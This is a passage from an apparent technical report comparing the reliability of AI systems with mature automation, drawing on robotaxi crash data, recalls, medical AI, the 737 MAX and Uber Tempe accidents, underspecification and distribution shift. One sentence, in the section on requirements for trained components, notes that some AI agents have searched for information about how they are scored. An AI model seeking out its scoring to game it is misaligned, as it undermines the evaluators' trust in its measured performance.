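The Austin result in the last column means little because IIHS had only 555,000 miles of data there. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. If officers there rarely record crashes without injuries, the human crash rate looks too low and Waymo's advantage looks smaller than it is. This is plausible, but it also shows how much the percentages depend on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate differs little between San Francisco and Phoenix, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco.

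IIHS also relied partly on the companies, because it used Waymo's mileage and the operators' own descriptions of their crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,450 such incidents and found that the descriptions leave out a lot. In 512 cases, a separate field on the form named a police agency, but the model classed 46% of them as not worth reporting because the description never mentioned the police. IIHS may therefore have missed some crashes, though Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human rate if it had missed half. Comparisons based on injuries and airbag deployments are more reliable because the form has separate fields for them.

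Many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash, with nobody inside to injure. Jang found no passengers in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, against 66% of crashes with human drivers, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars thus explained about 42% of the gap. If every Waymo had carried passengers and the same proportions applied, its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is on board, and that the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large, which seems a good answer.

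Critics also note, according to Quartz, that Waymo drives only on city streets it has mapped in advance. Weighting by district corrects for much of this, since the human drivers in the benchmark use the same parts of town. The weighting does not adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. None of the cities has much snow, so the result holds for the areas and conditions in which Waymo operates and may not carry over to a country road in winter.

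When a Waymo encounters something unusual, its software can send a question to a remote human assistant, who gives advice but does not steer. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post by an analyst critical of Tesla, found no remote operator driving at the time of the crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox. But the low crash rate still reflects the cars and the assistants together, much as aviation's reflects aircraft, pilots and controllers, so it does not measure how reliable the trained components are on their own.

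Waymo counts every crash, including those its cars did not cause, which avoids arguments about blame. Insurance claims come closer to measuring responsibility. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with human drivers of recent cars, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of the difference.

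Jang also compared rear-end crashes. Human drivers strike other vehicles as often as they are struck, but driverless cars were the striking vehicle only about once for every eight times they were struck. Abrupt braking could produce the same pattern by causing more collisions from behind. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, raised this concern in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, where she put the rate of rear-end collisions for self-driving cars at about twice the human rate. Later data do not show this higher rate for Waymo. According to *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS paper, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than they did with human drivers, and Waymos ran into others 91% less often.

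Waymo acknowledges that deaths are still too rare for a separate comparison and includes them in the serious-injury category. It also cites its simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are weaker evidence than the road record because they can test whether the software would repeat human mistakes, but can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

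### Comparison with mature automation

Converting Waymo's rate from miles to hours puts it in the same units as the targets for mature automated systems. The company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies a benchmark of about 58 and an actual count of about three. The city figures suggest two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, the rate is

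$$\frac{3}{271.3\times 10^{6}\,/\,20} \approx 2.2\times 10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}$$

or roughly two in ten million hours. The assumed speed makes little difference, since 15 mph gives 1.7 and 25 mph gives 2.8. The small count matters more. Chance alone could produce three crashes if the true rate were anywhere between about 0.5 and 6.5 in ten million hours.

The count may also be too low. A Waymo crash enters this category only if the company reported the injury as serious or fatal and a police report confirms it. If Waymo cannot get the police report in time, the case stays "unknown". Three more cases would double the hourly rate but still leave it about 90% below the human benchmark.

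Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 200 times aviation's target of one in a billion per flight hour, but the two figures measure different things. Aviation's target covers one catastrophic failure condition at a time, while Waymo's figure covers every crash that seriously injures at least one person, whatever the cause, including those in which someone else drove into the Waymo.

Boeing's figure for 2025, one fatal accident from any cause per 26 million flight hours, is a closer comparison for Waymo's one serious crash per 4.5 million hours. The harms still differ, and so do the tasks, because Waymo's cars share the street with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, so the gap can't be attributed to trained components alone.

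Crashing less often than human drivers also doesn't show that an AI driving system is as reliable as mature automation. The human benchmark is an average that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo has a model of an attentive, sober driver for use in simulation, but can't derive a crash rate from it because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Mature automated systems usually have to meet a standard set by the task itself. For example, a train control system must keep trains out of occupied sections, regardless of how often human drivers used to enter them.

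### Recalls and investigations

In October 2025, NHTSA began an evaluation after a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stop properly for a school bus. The Austin school district then reported 19 cases of Waymos passing stopped buses, although Texas law has a simple rule that drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of these cases came after Waymo had written to the district that software updates had solved the problem.

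Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall in December but declined to suspend its service in the school districts. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Robotaxi recalls are usually remote software updates. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus, and its software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past while children were boarding. Philip Koopman, a researcher in automated-vehicle safety, concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem.

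The Waymo did nothing unusual by the human benchmark, since five human drivers passed the same bus, but by the standard of train control it broke a fixed rule. The company had already tried to correct this behavior. The event does not affect Waymo's crash rate because there was no crash. It was a failure without an accident, in the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, and crash statistics do not count such failures.

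Several later failures involved unusual road conditions. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo began keeping its fleet off faster roads the same day, at times and places with a high risk of flooding. A permanent fix was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May.

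Waymo had recently begun driving on freeways, which its human benchmark excludes. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix passed signs for closed ramps and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced countermeasures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. By the end of June, Waymo had updated all its driverless cars. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* mentions an earlier recall of more than 1,200 Waymos after cars had hit gates, chains and other barriers.

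Like the A320 software repair of 2025, these corrections were fast because one company could change every affected vehicle. But Airbus could return to older software, while Waymo often had to keep its cars away from the hazard until it had written new software. Waymo is still discovering ordinary road conditions that its cars handle badly, as one would expect of a young system whose operating domain keeps growing.

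Probably the most notorious accident involving a driverless taxi in the United States, though not the deadliest, happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company recalled 950 vehicles, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

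In a crash database, this counts as one injury crash that another driver started. But the dragging matters most, because hardly any human driver would have moved off with a person under the car. The software pulled over, which is normally a safe response to a minor collision, when the only safe course was to stay still.

Seven months earlier, another Cruise car had run into the back of an articulated bus. IEEE Spectrum reports that the software estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and rejected correct readings from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Human drivers also hit buses, but rarely because they assume a length that contradicts what they see.

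In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) lists the collision as the subject of one of two open NTSB investigations. The collision was not an obvious failure, because a human driver might have hit the child harder, though a very cautious one might have been driving more slowly.

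### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla's Autopilot software requires a supervising driver, but the company began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. On 3 September, it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

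By November, NHTSA had recorded eight Cybercab crashes, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four of them involved versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor. The incidents include hitting a pothole at 5 mph and being rear-ended in traffic. Without the Cybercab's mileage, these reports can't be used to compare risk per mile. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the same limit for federal crash data in general.

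Motorhead counts 24 crashes across Tesla's whole driverless fleet in nearly two million miles up to September 2026, or about one every 83,000 miles. Fifteen of them happened in August and September. Fortune (2026) had earlier calculated one crash every 57,000 miles for the period when monitors were still on board, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers. The robotaxi and human figures cover different kinds of event, because Tesla must report even the lightest contact between a robotaxi and anything else.

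The title of Motorhead's post claims that Tesla's robotaxis have become less safe than humans, but the post offers no matched human benchmark. It mentions one driverless crash that put somebody in hospital. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have about six injury crashes over the same two million miles, most of them minor. This does not show that Tesla is safer than human drivers, because its cars may use different streets, the post may not list every injury, and two million miles is less than 1% of Waymo's total.

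A clearer difference from Waymo is that Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive the cars. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, and in four of them the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. Crash reports leave out takeovers that went well, so every remote takeover in them ended in a collision, as Loynds notes. The five cases still show that the software sometimes gets stuck and that remote driving carries its own risk.

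### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

By late 2024, the FDA had cleared 950 medical devices with AI components. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched these devices against the agency's recall database and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, because a single device can be recalled several times and one underlying problem can affect many devices. Of the 182 recalls, 109 involved wrong diagnoses or measurements and 44 involved delays or loss of function.

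The only comparison with other devices concerns timing. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route, known as 510(k). This route lets a manufacturer sell a device that is substantially equivalent to an existing one, without requiring a prospective trial on patients. Lee and colleagues suggest that the process may miss early failures of AI.

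They may be right, but much of the same pattern could arise because most AI-enabled devices are recent. If the FDA cleared a device at the end of 2023, any recall before November 2024 had to come in its first year, while an older device could also have had recalls in its fifth or tenth year. A fair comparison would use AI-enabled and conventional devices of the same age and type, and compare the share of each recalled within a year. The study reports a share of 3.4% for AI-enabled devices but gives no matching figure for conventional ones.

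Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure. A manufacturer that monitors its products closely may issue more of them, and the study leaves out software updates not labelled as recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that pressure from investors to launch quickly contributes to this gap, though wider use and better monitoring could also contribute. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

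After adjustment for company type, specialty and year of clearance, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This does not prove that validation prevents failures, because manufacturers that validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways. But it is consistent with a 2025 review, cited by Healthcare Brew, which found that AI programs with strong results before sale frequently perform worse in varied clinical settings.

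### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial can measure how a device performs in ordinary use much better than a list of recalls can. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results of a trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. For the other half, software scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. Generally, only images with high scores went to two radiologists, and one radiologist read the rest.

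Screening with AI support found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. The remaining cancers were found between screenings. Interim results showed that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening overstates the drop in missed cancers. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings fell by only 12%, a difference that could be due to chance. That fall alone would have raised the share found at screening to about 76%. The rest of the increase came from finding more cancers in total, some of which might not have caused symptoms before the next screening, or ever. Still, the trial provides good evidence that the software can replace much of the second radiologist's work without causing more cancers to be missed.

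The trial also provides a cleaner comparison than anything available for cars. It randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support, and the task, clinics and rules were the same for both groups, so the only systematic difference was how the images were read. But the comparison is with radiologists, not mature automation, and a radiologist still read every image. Screening with AI support still missed about one cancer in five. A shutdown system that failed on one demand in five would not reach the lowest safety integrity level, though a faint tumour on an X-ray is far harder to recognise than a pressure above 12 bar.

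## Accidents from wrong or missing requirements

A pressure shutdown specified to trip at 15 bar will fail if it is needed at 13 bar, even though every part of it works. Investigations of conventional control software keep finding faults of this kind, in which the system met its specification but the specification was wrong. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, part of the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, gives the example of a site that used its ordinary water supply for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm to tell staff when to make another supply available. When somebody shut off the water by mistake, the pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. The alarm could detect low pressure, as specified, but the designers had wanted it to show that there was no water.

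### The British study of 34 incidents

The best-known figures come from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on why control systems go wrong. Its analysis, which dates from the first edition in 1995, gave each of 34 incidents one primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) lists the percentage of incidents with each cause, and the last column shows the counts these percentages imply.

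| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Programming mistakes fall under design and implementation, so they can account for at most five of the 34 cases. In 22 cases, the primary cause was present before the system went into operation.

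The 34 incidents are not a random sample of failures. HSE compiled the booklet to raise awareness, using real incidents in which somebody could have prevented an obvious defect. It describes 12 in detail, including fatal crushing, amputations, gas releases and a listing drilling rig, and summarises the other 22. A regulator also hears mostly about failures that hurt people or nearly did, and rarely about a wrong set point that a technician noticed and corrected. Even if the sample were random, 15 cases out of 34 would be compatible with a true share of about 29% to 61%. The study is good evidence that bad specifications are a common cause of accidents, but the 44% should not be taken as a measurement of how common they are.

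Johnson and Holloway argue in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures* that hindsight inflates the number of accidents blamed on requirements, because after almost any accident one can think of a requirement that would have prevented it and call its absence the cause. The number also depends on the choice of categories. One study of more than 1,000 bug reports attributed 24% to requirements, while an earlier study of more than 16,000 attributed only 8%. Johnson and Holloway think the main difference is that the first study sorted bugs into nine broad categories and the second into several dozen. They also quote Ladkin's remark that a study at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory "that has become folklore" found that over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems are requirements errors.

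The objection seems right about the percentages. It is weaker where investigators can show that the components met their specification, because they can check this without guessing what the designers should have known.

### Spacecraft software that worked as designed

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo probes, and classed 87 of Voyager's and 122 of Galileo's as safety-related. These errors most often came from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft. Engineers caught them before launch, so the study shows which dangerous errors get into software but not which ones cause accidents.

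Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five spacecraft and launcher failures between 1996 and 1999. Leveson concludes that almost all software-related aerospace accidents involve flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do, and that the software usually behaved exactly as its designers intended.

Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because of a missing software requirement. Its descent engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander could tip over, so each leg had a sensor to detect contact with the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface, but the software requirements didn't mention this, and the programmers made no allowance for it. In the most likely account of the loss (nobody could recover the wreck), the software registered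 the false signal as a landing. When it began to use the sensor data at a height of 40 metres, it shut down the engines, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

The requirements called for protection against premature touchdown signals but didn't explain which signals the designers had in mind. The official report speculates that a programmer or reviewer who knew the reason for the requirement might have spotted the gap. Leveson adds that industry standards often forbid requirements about what software must *not* do, although safety requirements are often easiest to express that way.

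Other cases among the five fit Leveson's claim less well. A Milstar satellite ended up in a useless orbit because an engineer entered a wrong constant, which was an ordinary slip rather than a bad requirement. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because a program on the ground produced thruster data in English units instead of metric. According to one account, JPL never specified the units. According to the developers, the specification did require metric units, but they overlooked a conversion factor buried in an equation from an earlier mission. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, also among the five, belongs with failures of redundancy. Leveson's "almost all" therefore seems too strong for this small set, though flawed requirements clearly caused much of the damage.

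### The 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are the best-documented recent case in a mature industry. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing countered this partly with MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), a conventional software function that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

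MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle-of-attack sensor it was using gave a reading above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS did not compare them. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. According to FAA (2020), however, releasing the switches reset the function, and if the reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so several commands could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

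On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* reports that MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the flight. The crew kept trimming it back up but did not fully counter the last few commands, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

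On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. After two nose-down commands from MCAS, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft out of trim, so the crew had to keep pulling back on the control column. The flight data suggest that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before impact. MCAS then commanded the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

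During development, Boeing had rated unintended activation "major", meaning that it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. For this rating, Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, trim it out immediately, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* puts the expected response time at three seconds, and the Lion Air crew took longer.

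Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a failed sensor. Besides triggering MCAS, a false angle-of-attack reading makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Both accident crews had to deal with all of these warnings, which were absent from the simulator test.

Boeing's assumption had some basis, but a safety assessment needs one that holds for nearly every crew. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a different captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. He turned it back on, saw the problem return, turned it off again and landed safely. However, the NTSB notes that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and never as Boeing had assumed.

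The rating also affected the hardware. FAA rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. The "major" rating, which rested on an optimistic view of pilots, made it possible to certify a function that one bad sensor could set off.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but decided during development, in March 2016, to revise it for low speeds as well. Boeing reassessed the hazards after this change and kept the same hazard rating. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes the change as turning a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one. The review found that the certification process dealt well with individual changes but not with their combined effect on the whole aircraft, and that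 an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

Not every fault was in the requirements. The sensor's miscalibration was a repair error. Boeing had intended every MAX to display an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator, so the software did not do what its designers intended. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor, whereas a study like HSE's would have to assign the accident to just one.

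The main corrections to MCAS were new rules. It now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. An engineer can state each rule in a sentence and test whether the software follows it.

### Requirements for a trained component

Nobody can write a complete specification of "pedestrian", because people push prams, carry ladders, use wheelchairs and wear costumes. In place of a specification, developers use labelled examples and a training objective, which is a formula that scores how well the component's outputs match the labels. The examples may leave out an important case, or the objective may reward something other than what people want. Some AI agents have searched for information about how they are scored.

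The data and the objective may also fail to settle what the component should do. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on the usual test. This test uses examples that developers held back from training but drew from the same source. It estimates the average penalty

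$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

where $f$ is the model, $X$ an input, $Y$ its correct label, $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer and $P$ the source of the examples. If two models have the same $R_P$, the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other, however differently they behave on inputs that are rare in $P$ or missing from it.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose every pedestrian in the training and test images is upright and on a marked crossing, and no other object is either. Let $u$ be 1 for an upright object and $c$ be 1 for an object on a crossing, with both 0 otherwise, and let the model report a pedestrian when $au+bc$ is more than 0.5. Any positive $a$ and $b$ that add up to 1 give a perfect test score. But an upright person away from a crossing scores only $a$, so a model with $a=0.9$ will recognise that person and one with $a=0.1$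 will not, even though both did equally well on the test. A few training images of people elsewhere on the road would rule out the second model, but someone would have to think to include them.

Real models have too many internal numbers for anyone to see the ambiguity like this, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for it experimentally. They trained the same kind of model repeatedly, varying only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed that sets the model's starting values. Then they ran stress tests, which probe particular behaviours that the ordinary test misses. Models with equivalent scores on the ordinary test gave noticeably different results on the stress tests. This happened in all four areas where they tested deep learning models: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

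Underspecification is a different problem from training data in which a bad rule improves predictions. D'Amour and colleagues mention an example of the second problem, a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped to predict the label in those images, so any well-trained model would tend to use it. With underspecification, a good model may score just as well on the test, but the developers get a worse one by chance.

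The systems in these experiments are now several years old, and larger, more varied datasets should rule out many of the bad candidates. They can't rule out all of them, because the argument applies to any behaviour that the examples leave open. The practical remedy is to write down an expected behaviour, much like a traditional requirement, and test for it separately, but this works only for behaviours somebody has listed. For example, developers might specify that changing the colour of a person's coat must not change the answer.

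### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her as the car approached at about 45 mph.

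| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
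| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, and the system reported no faults during the trip, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Recognising objects in sensor data is a typical task for a trained component, and a person walking beside a bicycle at night is hard to recognise.

The problem was partly the wrong labels and partly how the software predicted movement. It predicted an object's path from its recent movements and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally have the goal of continuing along it. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. With no history, and no goal for anything labelled "other", it kept treating a woman who was steadily crossing the road as if she were standing still. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history,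 the software used the assigned goal and predicted that she would move along the next lane instead of across it.

The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. The software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crossing, but it could still predict that a person would cross elsewhere if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and could measure their speed. The gap was fatal in combination with the unstable labels and the lost history.

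Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. The software first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, so if it had predicted her path correctly then, the car could still have stopped in time. When it recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was too close to stop within those limits.

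The software then held back from braking for one second, also by design, because Uber was worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. After that, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake fully only when it could still prevent a collision. Uber relied on the human operator to handle emergencies, but she was looking down. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

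The Tempe crash is thus only partly an example of a trained component failing. Programmers could have found and changed the rules about discarded history, goals and braking without touching the classifier, and Uber later changed all three. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have begun to brake more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself. It shows that the sensor data were good enough for earlier braking, but not how much each correction contributed, because the new version also included other changes.

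### Cases nobody listed

Supporters of trained components can reply that missing cases are a bigger problem for written rules. MCAS followed its rules when a sensor gave an impossible reading, and it had no way to detect that something was wrong. A trained component can respond sensibly to a scene that nobody described in advance, because the scene resembles others in its training data. The National Academies similarly note that rule-based systems adapt poorly to unfamiliar situations. After years in which engineers designed visual features by hand, learned models cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from 26% to below 3%.

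This reply is convincing for perception, and Waymo's low crash rate suggests that learned behaviour can cope with a very wide variety of street scenes. But it is hard to predict which new cases it will handle. The National Academies also describe a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the track was changed slightly, human champions easily outperformed the drone. Its training had apparently not prepared it for a change that people would consider minor.

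The case missing in Tempe, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, was also an ordinary one that anyone listing what happens on city streets would soon include. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, but evidently either those trips did not expose the weakness or nobody fixed it.

Omissions are easier to find in written requirements than in training data. An engineer reading the description of MCAS could see that it used one sensor and could act repeatedly, but an engineer looking through a million labelled images would have trouble noticing the absence of people pushing bicycles at night. This advantage is limited, since MCAS was still certified after reviews by Boeing and the FAA. For systems like Uber's, it is sensible to combine learned recognition for what nobody can define with explicit requirements for what people can, such as remembering where an object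 was a second ago.

### How ISO 21448 treats harm without malfunction

Traditional safety standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars, concentrate on malfunctions. ISO 26262 would cover a car sensor that gave false readings like those in the MAX crashes. Nothing malfunctioned in this sense in the Tempe crash. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

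The standard covers both insufficient specifications, like Uber's rules for predicting paths, and insufficient performance, like a classifier that can't assign a stable label. Either weakness may cause no harm until a triggering condition occurs, such as a person wheeling a bicycle across a dark road. Developers have to search for these combinations of weakness and trigger, estimate the harm that could follow, and improve the function or restrict where and when it operates.

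The standard also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers test whether the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable. They must search for unknown ones, for example with long road tests, randomised simulations and monitoring after release, and each one they find moves into the known group. People crossing mid-block belonged in the known group from the start, so Uber would not have needed a long search to identify that scenario.

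Waymo's flooded-road incident in April 2026 is closer to the kind of case the second search is meant to find. No part was broken, and Waymo first responded by restricting where and in what conditions its cars could drive.

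## How trained components go wrong

Developers make a trained component by fitting a mathematical function to labelled examples. Training does not directly constrain what the function does with other inputs, and most of the characteristic failures of trained components result from this.

Suppose a component learns to read a dial gauge, and its four training examples show the needle at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, where the pressure is 0, 1, 2 and 3 bar. The obvious rule is that pressure equals position. But the function

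$$f(x)=x+c\,x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

also fits all four examples perfectly, whatever the value of $c$, because the second term is zero at each of them. With $c=0.1$, the component reads 1.56 bar when the needle is at 1.5, which is a harmless error. When the needle is at 5, it reads 17 bar, and with $c=-0.1$ it reads minus 7.

Real training uses far more examples and tends to favour smooth functions, so trained components usually do well on inputs that resemble their examples. But resemblance is hard to define for photographs or sentences, so nobody can say exactly which inputs are close enough to the examples for a component to handle well. A programmer's rule that "pressure equals position" may also be wrong at 5, but anybody can read the rule and see what it will output there.

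### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained and tested on and the inputs it receives in service. It can raise the failure rate a lot even if the component stays the same. Suppose the camera over the cutting machine misses a person in 0.1% of daylight images and 20% of images taken at dusk. If 1% of the test images are taken at dusk, the camera misses about 0.3% of people in the test. If 30% of the images in winter are taken at dusk, it misses about 6%, which is 20 times the test rate.

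Pan and colleagues list two forms of shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answers don't, as with the dusk images. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when a plant adopts a new maintenance procedure and its agent keeps recommending the old one. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability expires whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its documents change materially, and that engineers must then retest whatever the change affects. This is demanding for products that suppliers update every few months.

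Conventional software also fails when its surroundings change, but its inputs often have known limits. A program can reject a pressure of minus 7 bar, and Boeing could have made MCAS reject an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees with a line or two of code. But every pixel in a photo taken at dusk has a valid value, so checking the range of each value won't flag the photo.

### Misleading cues and small changes

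A trained component may rely on a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it, like the ink marks around suspicious spots in the skin cancer images. Engineers call this shortcut learning. Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that people find easy. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one on the page. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the testers had changed the riddle's key condition.

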